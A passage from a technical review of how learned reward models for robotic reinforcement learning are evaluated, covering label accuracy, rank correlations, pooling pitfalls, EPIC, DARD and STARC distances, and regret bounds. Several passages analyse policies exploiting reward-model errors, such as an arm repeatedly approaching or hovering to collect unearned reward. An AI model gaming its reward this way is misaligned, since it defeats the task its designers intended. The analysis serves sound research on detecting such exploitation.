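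In simulation, it is usually simpler to train the model on noisy labels and test it against the scripted returns, which contain no label noise. Correcting for label noise is mainly useful for human labels and for datasets that store the labels without the rewards.

### The ceiling under a stochastic teacher

Even a perfect model will disagree with some labels from B-Pref's Stoc teacher, which sometimes picks the segment with the lower return. The best accuracy to expect is the average probability that the teacher picks the segment with the higher return:

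$$\text{ceiling}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta|\Delta R_i|}}$$

where $\Delta R_i$ is the difference in scripted return for pair $i$ and $\beta$ is the teacher's rationality constant. For the ten pairs in the example, with $\beta=1$, the ceiling is 89%. Model 1 can expect to score 79% and model 2 77%, so the ten-point difference between them has shrunk to two.

If every return in the table were a tenth as large, the ceiling would fall to 60%. Model 1 would score 57% and model 2 58%, which reverses their order. A wrong choice lowers a model's score only slightly when the teacher's label is close to a coin flip, and for small differences in return, the drop is almost proportional to the difference. Model 1's single mistake spans 6 points, while model 2's two mistakes span 1 and 2. With a noisy enough teacher, label accuracy starts to reflect the size of a mistake, though only as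 a side effect of the noise.

An accuracy of 58% would be close to the best possible, although it would look poor on its own. Results from a stochastic teacher are hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the highest achievable accuracy.

### The labeller and the reward model

"Preference accuracy" can refer to the judge that supplies the labels or to the reward model trained on them, and either may be more accurate than the other. Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of pairs. If the errors are random, they tend to cancel out over many labels, and the reward model may recover the script exactly. It would then score 100% against the script but 90% against the judge's held-out labels. If the errors are systematic, the reward model can learn them. For example, the judge might favour clips where the gripper is near the handle, even when the drawer hasn't moved. A reward model that learned such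 errors perfectly would score 90% against the script and 100% against the judge's held-out labels. Testing on the judge's labels would therefore favour the worse model.

Some methods add a stage between the script and the reward model. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a handful of labelled pairs to generate labels for many more. In Meta-World, the generated labels match the script on 97.4% of pairs for opening a drawer, 95.2% for sliding a plate, 93.1% for opening a door and 67.0% for sweeping an object into a hole. An average over these tasks could hide the low agreement on sweeping. These figures measure the accuracy of the training labels, so the reward model fitted to them still needs a separate test.

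### How accurate VLM labels are

In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested VLM labels against scripted rewards on seven simulated tasks. They used GPT-4V for folding cloth and Gemini-Pro for the other six tasks. The VLM received two images and a sentence describing the goal. It first wrote a comparison of the images, then chose one or stated no preference. In the Meta-World tasks, they made the robot transparent so that the VLM would focus on the object.

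The pairs were sorted into ten groups by the difference in task progress, such as how far a drawer had moved. As the difference grew, the VLM generally gave more correct labels, fewer wrong ones and fewer statements of no preference. This pattern was clearest for balancing a pole, opening a drawer and pushing a ball into a goal. Correct labels outnumbered wrong ones overall on every task, but the rewards learned from these labels were noisy and often dipped during an expert execution.

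The newest comparable figures come from Wu and colleagues, who tested five open VLMs on frames from one recording of each of four Meta-World tasks. Their prompt encouraged caution, and they measured difficulty by the distance between frames.

| Frames apart | No answer | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
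| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

The later rows cover fewer tasks, and the last has only drawer opening and button pressing. On those two tasks, accuracy rises from 59% in the first row to 99.7% in the last, and missing answers fall from 69% to 28%, so the trend is not just a result of the changing set of tasks. Counting each missing answer as half correct lowers the average accuracy over tasks to about 52% for the closest frames and 86% for the most distant.

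Wu and colleagues conclude from an average accuracy of 92.3% that VLM feedback is reliable in their setting. However, the test is easy in some respects, because two frames from a single demonstration differ mainly in how far the task has progressed. A policy in training produces attempts that fail in different ways. A VLM may easily recognize that a drawer is further open but still have difficulty comparing a gripper that missed the handle with one that slipped off it.

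They also used these measurements to build a scripted teacher that abstains and errs most often on close pairs, which is more realistic than flipping every label with the same probability. The teacher uses the difference in scripted return as a stand-in for how different two frames look, which they acknowledge is a heuristic.

Tests on more varied material give lower figures. In *CoRe*, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right on 77% of the video pairs and 73% of the single-image pairs for which it gave a preference. It gave no preference on 43% of the single-image pairs. *VLM-AR3L* reports more than 70% accuracy for the same VLM on every task, and lower accuracy on most tasks for the smaller GPT-4.1-nano. It used 100 pairs per task, so a score of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, or more if the pairs share executions. All these VLMs are well behind the current frontier.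 *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* uses a newer one, GPT-5.6 Luna, but evaluates it by the success of the policies trained on its rankings.

A label can contradict the scripted reward without being wrong. In Meta-World's sweeping task, the scripted reward includes a term for grasping the cube, although the arm can push it into the hole without grasping it. Wang and colleagues told their VLM only to minimise the distance between cube and hole. If the VLM ranks an arm that pushes the cube closer above one that grips it further away, the test may record an error even if a person would have chosen the same way.

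## Correlation with the scripted reward

Label accuracy reduces each pair of executions to a winner and a loser. Correlation uses the scores themselves, or their ranks. Researchers use three coefficients, and for the five executions in the previous example they disagree about which model follows the script better:

| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Spearman | 0.90 | 0.70 |
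| Kendall | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Label accuracy, all ten pairs | 90% | 80% |

### What each coefficient ignores

*Pearson's coefficient* measures straight-line agreement. With $x_i$ for the model's score of execution $i$, $y_i$ for its scripted return, and bars for the averages,

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1. Adding a constant to the model's scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change it.

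Extreme values can dominate Pearson's coefficient. Execution E has a return of 10, while the others have returns of 1 to 4, and model 2's coefficient is 0.94 mostly because it scores E correctly. Without E, model 2's coefficient falls to 0.40 and model 1's rises to 0.98. The coefficient also drops when the relationship is curved, even if the model puts every execution in the right order.

*Spearman's coefficient* is Pearson's coefficient applied to ranks. Without ties it simplifies to

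$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of execution $i$. Model 1 swaps D and E, so two executions are one place out and $\rho$ is $1-12/120$, or 0.9. Model 2 ranks A two places too high and B and C one place too low, which gives 0.7. Because of the squares, one badly misplaced execution costs more than several slightly misplaced ones. Like label accuracy, the coefficient ignores the distance between scores.

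*Kendall's coefficient* counts pairs. If the model and the script agree on the order of $P$ pairs and disagree on $Q$, and there are no ties,

$$\tau=\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

Model 1 orders nine pairs correctly and one incorrectly, for a $\tau$ of 0.8. This coefficient also ignores distances and weights every pair equally.

### Kendall's coefficient and label accuracy

Label accuracy over the same pairs is $P/(P+Q)$. A little algebra gives

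$$\text{label accuracy}=\frac{\tau+1}{2}$$

A $\tau$ of 0.8 therefore corresponds to an accuracy of 90%, and a $\tau$ of 0.6 to 80%. Because each can be calculated from the other, reporting both over the same pairs adds no evidence. The margin of error doubles when accuracy is converted to $\tau$, so a margin of 3 percentage points becomes 0.06.

Ties break this link. The usual correction, *tau-b*, is

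$$\tau_b=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

where $X_0$ counts the pairs that only the model ties and $Y_0$ the pairs that only the script ties. A learned model almost never gives two states exactly the same score, but a scripted reward often does. Suppose the script pays 1 on a tenth of the steps and 0 on the rest. Only about 18% of pairs then have a winner. A model that scores every rewarded step above every unrewarded one has an accuracy of 100% on those pairs, yet its tau-b is only $\sqrt{0.18}$, or 0.42. A low tau-b on a task with a nearly binary reward may say more about the reward than about the model.

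### Steps, segments and whole executions

A researcher can correlate the learned and scripted rewards at every step, over segments or over whole executions, and the results can differ widely, partly because random errors cancel in a sum. Suppose the scripted reward barely changes within a 25-step segment, and the model's score is that reward plus an independent error at each step, with three times the reward's variance. The Pearson correlation is 0.5 per step but 0.94 per segment, so the same model would look mediocre or excellent depending on which one a paper reports.

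A more serious problem is that totals can agree while the model rewards the wrong steps. Here are three short executions, each with three steps:

| Execution | Scripted reward | Model's score | Total under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| G | 0, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 3 |
| H | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 6 |

The totals match exactly, so all three coefficients equal 1 across executions. Within G and H the Pearson correlation is −1, and over all nine steps it is about zero. Preference training allows this kind of mistake because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the total for each segment. With longer segments, the learned model can assign credit further from the correct step.

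The mistake can matter a lot once a policy trains on the model. In H, the model gives the most reward for the first step, when the arm approaches the object. An arm could approach, back away and approach again, collecting the 3 points each time without finishing the task. None of the recorded executions does this, so the problem doesn't show up in the totals. Moving credit to earlier steps is not always harmful, though, since some forms of reward shaping do this without changing the best policy.

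Correlating step by step within each execution would expose the reversed credit in G and H. But it would miss a model that follows the script closely within every execution and still gives a failed attempt a higher total than a successful one. A thorough test therefore reports both the step-by-step correlation and the correlation between totals across executions.

### How pooling produces a high correlation

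Combining executions from different tasks can hide a complete failure to rank them within a task. Suppose a model scores three attempts at a hard task and three at an easy one:

| Task | Scripted returns | Model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Easy | 8, 9, 10 | 10, 9, 8 |

Within each task, the model ranks every pair of executions in the wrong order, and all three coefficients are −1. Across all six executions, Pearson's coefficient is 0.90, Spearman's 0.54 and Kendall's 0.20. The model has learned only that attempts at the easy task receive more reward. This is useless for training, because a policy practising the hard task cannot receive the easy task's reward.

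Pooling can also make a good model look bad. If the model ranked each task's attempts perfectly but scored the hard task 8, 9, 10 and the easy one 1, 2, 3, the pooled Pearson correlation would be −0.90. Differences in reward scale make this more likely. McLean and colleagues report that returns vary less from task to task under Meta-World's V2 rewards than under V1, which reduces the problem.

Within a single task, mixing random and expert behaviour has a similar effect. Suppose a model can tell ten executions by an untrained policy from ten by an expert, but guesses at the order within each group. Of the 190 pairs, 100 contain one execution from each group, and the model ranks all of these correctly. It also gets about half of the other 90 right, for an accuracy of 76% and a $\tau$ of 0.53. Pearson's coefficient would be even higher, about 0.96, if the gap between the groups were ten times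 the spread within each, for both the scripted and the learned reward.

A researcher can avoid these problems by calculating the coefficient separately for each kind of policy within each task before averaging. The separate values are also worth reporting, because an average of 0.6 could come from ten tasks at 0.6 or from six at 1 and four at 0.

### Rewarding DINO

*Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward model on pairs of states drawn across executions and within one execution. The model takes two camera images and a sentence describing the goal, and returns one score. A pretrained image network, DINOv3, and a small language model supply the features, and training updates only a small network on top of them. The training data came from 770 executions of 24 Meta-World tasks and a simulated cube-picking task. The labels compared the scripted rewards of single states,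 so training did not require assigning credit among the steps of a segment.

For the first test, Krack and colleagues compared states from the same task, often from different executions, and left out pairs whose rewards differed by less than 1% of the task's range. Accuracy exceeded 80% for differences between 6% and 70% of that range, then fell for larger ones. They attribute the drop to how they collected the data. Their expert switches to random actions once it has solved the task, and the reward can drop sharply when an object slips from the gripper, even though the images before and after look almost the same. A pair with a large reward difference can therefore still be hard for a model that works from images. They also picked the best camera view and wording for each task, which probably inflates the accuracy somewhat.

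The second test computed Kendall's coefficient within single executions, using ten expert and ten random executions for each task. They describe it as covering consecutive pairs, but their formula counts all pairs. The model did much better on expert executions than on random ones, even though it had trained on both. Rewards stay low and close together when the arm moves at random, so the correct order depends on tiny differences. An average over both kinds would hide the model's weakness on random movement, which is how a new policy behaves when it starts to learn.

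Krack and colleagues tested the model on closing a drawer, a task held out of training, although the model had trained on opening one. Accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.51 and Kendall's coefficient from 0.82 to 0.47. On expert executions, the coefficient fell less, from 0.94 to 0.72. They attribute the decline to the scripted reward for closing a drawer, which is mostly binary and almost always zero in random executions, whereas the model's scores vary continuously.

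That explanation fits Kendall's coefficient better than it fits the accuracy. Ties can lower the coefficient whatever the model does, but the accuracy test leaves out near-ties, and an accuracy of 0.51 is no better than guessing. Together, the results suggest that the model could often order moments within one attempt but couldn't compare moments from different attempts. Without ties, a coefficient of 0.47 would correspond to an accuracy of about 0.74, so either number alone would be misleading.

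Ranks don't reflect how confident a model is, which Krack and colleagues checked separately. They converted the difference between two states' scores into a probability that the first state has the higher reward, then compared these probabilities with how often it did. After they tuned a single scaling parameter on part of the evaluation data, the probabilities were off by 4.3 percentage points on average. A more flexible adjustment reduced the error to 0.1 points.

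They also trained policies from scratch on eight of the training tasks, with the success signal as the basic reward and the model's scores as shaping. Most tasks needed either this shaping or the full scripted reward, while the success signal alone was enough for a few, such as closing a window. No policy solved the assembly task within a million steps under any of the rewards. The scores can therefore help a policy find success, but the experiment didn't test what a policy would learn from the scores alone.

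### The trajectory alignment coefficient

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) renames Kendall's tau-b the *trajectory alignment coefficient* and uses it to compare a person's ranking of executions with their ranking by discounted return under a reward function. The coefficient can also compare two reward functions, with the scripted reward's ranking replacing the person's.

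Their example is a self-driving car with four possible outcomes. The reward function assigns 10 to a safe drive, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash. The fourth outcome is a gamble with a 90% chance of the safe drive and a 10% chance of the crash, so its expected return is $0.9\times 10-0.1\times 50=4$. The reward function therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, but a person would probably rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6$, or 0.67. The pair they disagree on determines whether the car sets off when it can't rule out a crash.

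Potential-based shaping, a standard form of reward shaping, can't change the coefficient if the items in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Muslimani and colleagues prove this for tasks that never end. If the starting states differ, some shaping term can reverse a comparison.

Since people can't rank thousands of executions, one study tested how many are needed to score a reward function. The test task was a small grid world in which an agent has to find food and water. The study scored 54 reward functions on a sample of executions and on a reference set of 1,200, then measured how well the two sets of scores agreed. The average correlation was 0.83 with 12 executions, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. With 12, the correlation varied noticeably depending on which executions were drawn (standard deviation 0.11).

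The executions came from partly trained agents, four each with low, medium and high returns. This variety helps reveal errors in different parts of the task, but it also makes the ranking easier. Of the 66 pairs among the 12 executions, 48 contain executions from different groups. A reward function that ranked the groups correctly but guessed within them would still score about 0.73.

In one study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose which of two reward functions better matched an expert's ranking. They chose the one that trained the better policy 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% when they also saw the coefficient. The "expert" was the task's own performance measure, so the study shows agreement with a script rather than with a person. The two functions also differed greatly in 11 of the 12 pairs, where one trained policies to an average return of about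 30 or more and the other to less than 2.

The coefficient has since become a way to compare learned rewards with scripted ones. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports it for five learning methods on three simulated movement tasks, including PEBBLE from the B-Pref benchmark and the paper's own method, R4:

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RbRL | QPA | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
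| Walker, walking | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Cheetah, running | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Humanoid, standing | 0.35 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

Excluding ties, PEBBLE's rewards order about 94% of pairs correctly for the cheetah and 68% for the humanoid. The executions come from training, so they include both early flailing and what the policy learned later. If each method was scored on its own run, executions from a policy that never improved would be harder to rank because their returns would be similar. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from the policies' behaviour rather than the reward models. Scoring every method on the same executions would show whether they do.

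*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) keeps the same formula and takes the coefficient from reward tuning into reward learning.

### Eureka: low correlation and better policies

A reward function can correlate poorly with the scripted reward and still train a better policy. The best-known evidence comes from *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), an early system in which the language model GPT-4 wrote reward functions as code. In each round, Eureka generated 16 candidates, trained a policy on each, and asked GPT-4 to improve the best one. Each search had five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task.

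To see whether GPT-4 had merely rewritten existing rewards, they took nine tasks from the Isaac Gym simulator that came with rewards written by experts. They gathered every step from a training run on a Eureka reward, calculated both rewards at each step, and took the Pearson correlation. They then compared it with the policy's performance on a separate measure of the task, on a scale where 0 matches a policy trained on that measure directly (the "sparse" reward) and 1 matches a policy trained on the human-written reward:

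$$\text{human-normalised score}=\frac{\text{Eureka}-\text{sparse}}{|\text{human}-\text{sparse}|}$$

Most of the Eureka rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, yet trained better policies. The correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks, and Ma and colleagues suspect that the human rewards leave more room for improvement on those tasks. In a few cases the correlation was negative. It was −0.26 for a reward for turning an object in a robot hand, which scored 1.45, and −0.30 for a reward for opening a cabinet drawer, which scored 11.98.

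The cabinet score exaggerates the improvement, partly because it is divided by a small gap between the human and sparse rewards. The underlying measure is the share of attempts in which the drawer opens far enough, so Eureka can beat the sparse reward by at most 100 percentage points. A ratio of 11.98 therefore requires the human and sparse rewards to be within about 8 points of each other.

The formula for the cabinet reward also shows how Pearson's coefficient can understate agreement. It includes the term $e^{20x}$, where $x$ is how far the drawer is open. The term equals 1 when the drawer is closed and about 2,440 at the success threshold of 0.39, so a few late steps outweigh all the earlier ones. For openings of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the term has a Pearson correlation of only 0.78 with the opening itself, even though both put the steps in the same order. This steep growth alone can't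 make the coefficient negative, so the two cabinet rewards must also have ranked some steps differently.

Eureka selects rewards by how well their policies perform, so a weakly correlated reward that trained a bad policy was unlikely to be selected. The results show that a reward can be useful without resembling the human-written one, but because of this selection, they don't show how often weakly correlated rewards work. If a learned model was meant to copy the scripted reward, a correlation of −0.3 would still mean that it had failed to do so, even if the policy turned out well.

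### Correlation with time

*Value-order correlation* (VOC) is the rank correlation between a model's scores along an execution and the time at which each state occurred:

$$\text{VOC}=\operatorname{rank\text{-}corr}\big((1,2,\dots,T),\ (\hat r_1,\hat r_2,\dots,\hat r_T)\big)$$

VOC equals 1 if the score rises at every step. The formula doesn't use the scripted reward, so researchers can also calculate VOC for recordings of real robots, which have no scripted reward. They usually calculate it on successful demonstrations, assuming that later moments are closer to the goal.

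Correlation with the scripted reward and VOC differ when progress reverses. Suppose an arm picks up a puck, drops it, picks it up again and delivers it, and the scripted reward at six moments is 0, 2, 5, 1, 4 and 10. A perfect copy of the script has a correlation of 1 with the scripted reward but a VOC of only 0.71. A score that climbs steadily has a VOC of 1 but a correlation of only 0.71 with the scripted reward, because it keeps rising when the arm drops the puck. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, make the same objection to tests of frame order, which any score that rises with time will pass, whether or not it tracks the task.

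Even a successful execution by an expert can contain steps away from the goal. Krack and colleagues plot one in which the arm first moves away from a drawer and then closes it. Their model's score falls as the arm moves away, which lowers the model's VOC, and peaks when the drawer closes. They point out that a model trained to follow the order of these frames would encourage a robot to move away from the drawer first.

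## What the mathematics guarantees

Short proofs show why a reward model can differ from the scripted reward on many segments and still have the same best policy. They also show why a policy trained with a reward model can fail even when that model matches the scripted reward on almost all the recorded data.

### Rewards that share a best policy

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a less obvious change is also safe. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a *potential*, and add the change in potential to the reward for each step:

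$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows $s$, and this method is called *potential-based shaping*. In the button task, the potential could rise as the gripper nears the button. With a discount of 1, the arm earns extra reward as it approaches and loses all of it if it retreats, so it gains nothing by approaching repeatedly. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses without this property. They also proved that no other kind of bonus is safe in every environment.

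Shaping can reverse a preference label. With a discount of 1, the shaping terms along a segment sum to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start.

| Segment | Scripted partial return | Potential at start and end | Shaping adds | Shaped partial return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: gripper approaches the button | 3 | 1, 3 | 2 | 5 |
| B: gripper stays beside the button | 4 | 3, 3 | 0 | 4 |

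The script prefers B and the shaped reward prefers A, so a model identical to the shaped reward would get this pair wrong. Over a whole episode, the same cancellation leaves the final potential minus the initial one. If every episode starts at a potential of 1, and the potential counts as zero once the episode is over, shaping lowers every policy's return by exactly 1. The best policy doesn't change. (Without the rule about the end, a policy could earn extra by finishing somewhere with a high potential.)

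A model fitted to B-Pref's segment labels is unlikely to contain shaping, because its loss rises when shaping makes it rank two segments in the opposite order to their label. A model trained on whole executions, or on progress through a video, may well contain some. Pairs of whole executions that start from the same state test such a model more fairly than pairs of segments do.

### A bonus for every step

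Adding the same constant to the reward at every step can change which policy is best if policies affect how long an episode lasts. When every episode runs for 500 steps, a bonus of 1 per step adds 500 points to every policy's return, so their ranking stays the same. But suppose that pressing the button gives 10 points and ends the episode, which otherwise runs for 500 steps. Without the bonus, an arm that presses the button gets 10 points and one that never does gets 0. With the bonus, an arm that presses it at step 50 gets 60 points and one that never does gets 500.

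A negative constant causes the opposite problem. If a walking robot's episode ends when it falls, and the robot loses a point for every step it stays upright, the best policy is to fall over immediately.

This is a practical risk because comparisons between equally long segments don't determine the constant. A model could have perfect label accuracy on them and a perfect step-by-step correlation, and still train an arm never to press the button. Because Meta-World's episodes have a fixed length, the problem would appear only when someone used the model in a task that can end early.

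### EPIC: a distance that ignores shaping

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between two reward functions that is unaffected by scale or potential-based shaping. Calculating it takes three steps and doesn't involve training a policy.

1. *Canonicalise.* The program converts each reward function into a standard form that is the same for all its shaped versions:

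$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

2. *Correlate.* It draws transitions from a chosen data distribution and calculates Pearson's coefficient $\rho$ between the two standard forms, which removes differences in scale.
3. *Convert.* It turns the correlation into a distance, $D=\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

In the first step, a state $S$, an action $A$ and another state $S'$ are drawn independently. Any potential added at $s$ or $s'$ also enters the averages with the opposite sign, so it cancels.

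An example with two states, *far* and *near*, shows this. Let the original reward be zero everywhere, the discount 1, and the potential 0 at far and 2 at near. The shaped reward is then 2 for moving from far to near, −2 for moving back and 0 for staying. If the program draws each state half the time, the average shaped reward is −1 starting from near, 1 starting from far and 0 overall. The standard form of the reward for moving from far to near is therefore $2+(-1)-1-0=0$, the same as the original reward.

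The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. A small distance requires a very high correlation. For example, a distance of 0.1 requires a correlation of 0.98.

EPIC depends on the transitions used in the second step. Gleave and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze, where a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it pays more than at the goal. They compared it with models learned from reward values and from preferences:

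| Reward | Distance on random behaviour | On expert behaviour | On a mixture | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

A policy trained on the true reward scored −5.2. Random behaviour seldom reaches the misleading spot, and the expert has no reason to go there. On either kind of data alone, Mirage looks better than both learned models. The problem shows up only with the mixture, because its executions sometimes get past the wall and then wander.

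Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits regret. For finite sets of states and actions,

$$\text{regret}\le\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the scripted rewards. $K$ measures how well the data covers the two best policies, one for the script and one for the model. At any point in an episode, neither policy may make a transition more than $K$ times as often as it occurs in the data.

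The bound is very loose. If every scripted reward is 1 or −1, regret cannot exceed $2/(1-\gamma)$ anyway, so the bound adds information only when the distance is below $1/(8K)$. With perfect coverage ($K=1$), the correlation must be above 0.969. If the best policy relies on transitions that are 1,000 times rarer in the data, the correlation must be above 0.99999997. Regret goes to zero as the distance does, but a distance measured on a robot task will rarely be small enough to give a useful limit.

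### DARD and impossible transitions

EPIC pairs states at random in its first step, so some pairs may represent moves that no robot could make. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned model's training data contains nothing like this, so the model's score for such a move is arbitrary, but EPIC still includes it in the averages.

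Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws each next state from the simulator or from a learned model of it. Almost every transition it scores is then possible. The other two steps stay the same. Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances on a simulated arm that reaches for a target, using data from random actions:

| Reward model | EPIC | DARD | Return of trained policy |
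|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC rates the second model as closer to the ground truth, although the policy trained with it was much worse. DARD ranks the two models correctly, and both results also hold on data from an expert. Because this is only one pair of models, it doesn't show how often EPIC fails in this way.

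The problem affects models that score a move from one state to the next, as these did, but not the B-Pref models, which score a state and an action. An arm can attempt any action in any state, so EPIC never tests the B-Pref models on teleporting. If the model and the script both score single states, the standard form reduces to $\gamma$ times the difference between the next state's reward and the average reward. EPIC is then ordinary Pearson correlation on a different scale.

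DARD has its own weakness on robot tasks because it compares each transition with others that start nearby. If all of these have almost the same reward, noise in the model dominates the result. Wulfe and colleagues found DARD poorly suited to tasks with short time steps and smooth rewards, such as the negative distance to a goal. Much of a typical Meta-World reward is smooth in this way.

### STARC: bounds in both directions

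A reward model that takes only a state and an action can still contain potential shaping. In a predictable simulator, it can learn where each action leads and add the change in potential without needing the next state as an input. EPIC generally doesn't remove this shaping, because it averages over unrelated next states instead of the ones the action would produce.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that does remove it. One version uses the standard form

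$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb E_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V(s)+\gamma V(S')\big]$$

where $S'$ is drawn from the real consequences of the action. $V(s)$ is the total future reward that some fixed policy, such as random movement, would collect from state $s$ under $R$. The program then divides each standard form by its overall size and measures the distance $d$ between the results. This distance is zero exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order.

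Write $J$ for a policy's expected scripted return. If the reward model rates policy 2 at least as highly as policy 1, then

$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)\le U\,(J_{\max}-J_{\min})\,d$$

for some constant $U$ that does not depend on the two rewards. There is also a lower bound. For some pair of policies that the model ranks this way, the loss is at least $L\,(J_{\max}-J_{\min})\,d$, with $L$ another positive constant. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a low worst-case loss.

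EPIC provides neither guarantee. Its upper bound grows with the size of the reward values, and shaping can make those very large while leaving every policy's return about the same. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can provide a lower bound for every environment. If the next state were random whatever the robot did, all policies would be equally good and regret would be zero for any two rewards. Skalse and colleagues avoid this objection by calculating the distance for one particular environment.

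The experiment compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small, randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, 0.86 for the version above, and 0.87 when that version used a different measure of size.

Results on a simulated reaching arm were less precise. The distance between the true reward and a shaped copy should have been 0, but the estimate from samples was about 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order is right, but the bounds apply to the exact distance, so they guarantee little about a real reward model when the estimate can be off by 0.90.

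### What a robot benchmark may lack

All three distances need a scripted reward that a program can evaluate on any transition. LIBERO doesn't have a dense one, and a dataset that stores labels without rewards has none. The reward must also depend only on the current transition. Meta-World's V1 rewards break this condition, and so does a VLM that gives one score to a whole video.

DARD and STARC also need a way to sample what would happen after actions the robot didn't take. A simulator can usually provide this, but if the reward model scores images, the simulator must also render each sampled state. STARC's theory covers finite sets of states and actions in tasks that never end, whereas Meta-World has continuous states and episodes of fixed length.

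*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to evaluate reward models without a scripted reward. The method uses the preferred executions in a set of comparisons to estimate how an expert values each action. It uses these values to build a series of steadily better policies, then checks whether the reward model ranks them in the same order. The guarantee of steady improvement assumes that every preferred execution came from an optimal policy. That assumption fits B-Pref's labels poorly, because both segments in a comparison usually come from a policy that is still learning.

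### How a small error permits a large loss

A reward model that does well on a held-out test can still cause a large loss, because training moves the policy away from the test data. The worst case is easy to construct if the researcher measures average error on a fixed dataset, the policy is free to do whatever the model scores highest, and some bad behaviour is rare in the data.

Suppose the steps of a bad policy make up only a small share $\delta$ of the dataset. A model could copy the script everywhere else and score these steps just above the script's maximum. Its average error would be at most roughly $\delta$ times the range of the reward. No other policy can collect more than the script's maximum at every step, so the model would rank the bad policy highest.

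In the button task, suppose one segment in 1,000 shows the gripper hovering just in front of the button. The script scores hovering at about 2 points a step and a fully pressed button at 10. A learned model that scores hovering at 11 and matches the script everywhere else has an average error of 0.009 points a step, and its label accuracy on random pairs is at least 99.8%. Yet a policy trained on it will hover, and will score about 1,000 points an episode under the script when it could have scored nearly 5,000.

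Collecting more data doesn't rule this out. If $n$ bad behaviours share no steps, then in any dataset at least one of them makes up at most $1/n$ of the data. For a robot arm, $n$ can be large because the arm can hover in many different places.

A guarantee returns when the error is small relative to the coverage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error per step and $T$ the length of an episode. Suppose that neither the script's best policy nor the trained policy spends more than $K$ times as large a share of its steps on any transition as the dataset does. The model can then misjudge either policy's return by at most $TK\varepsilon$. At worst it underrates the best policy by that much and overrates the trained one by the same amount, so

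$$\text{regret}\le 2TK\varepsilon$$

For the hovering policy, $K$ is about 1,000 and the bound is 9,000 points, more than the maximum possible score for an episode. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 50 points would require an error of 0.00005 points a step, 180 times smaller than the measured error.

Improving coverage is usually easier than getting the error that low. If the researcher adds executions from the trained policy until they make up half the dataset, $K$ for that policy falls to 2 or less. The model's average error on the new data rises to about 4.5 points, which exposes the fault. Retraining on corrected labels may produce a policy that exploits a different mistake, so the researcher has to repeat the test on each new policy. The dataset also has to cover the policy that scores best under the script, and there may be no executions that resemble it until training succeeds.

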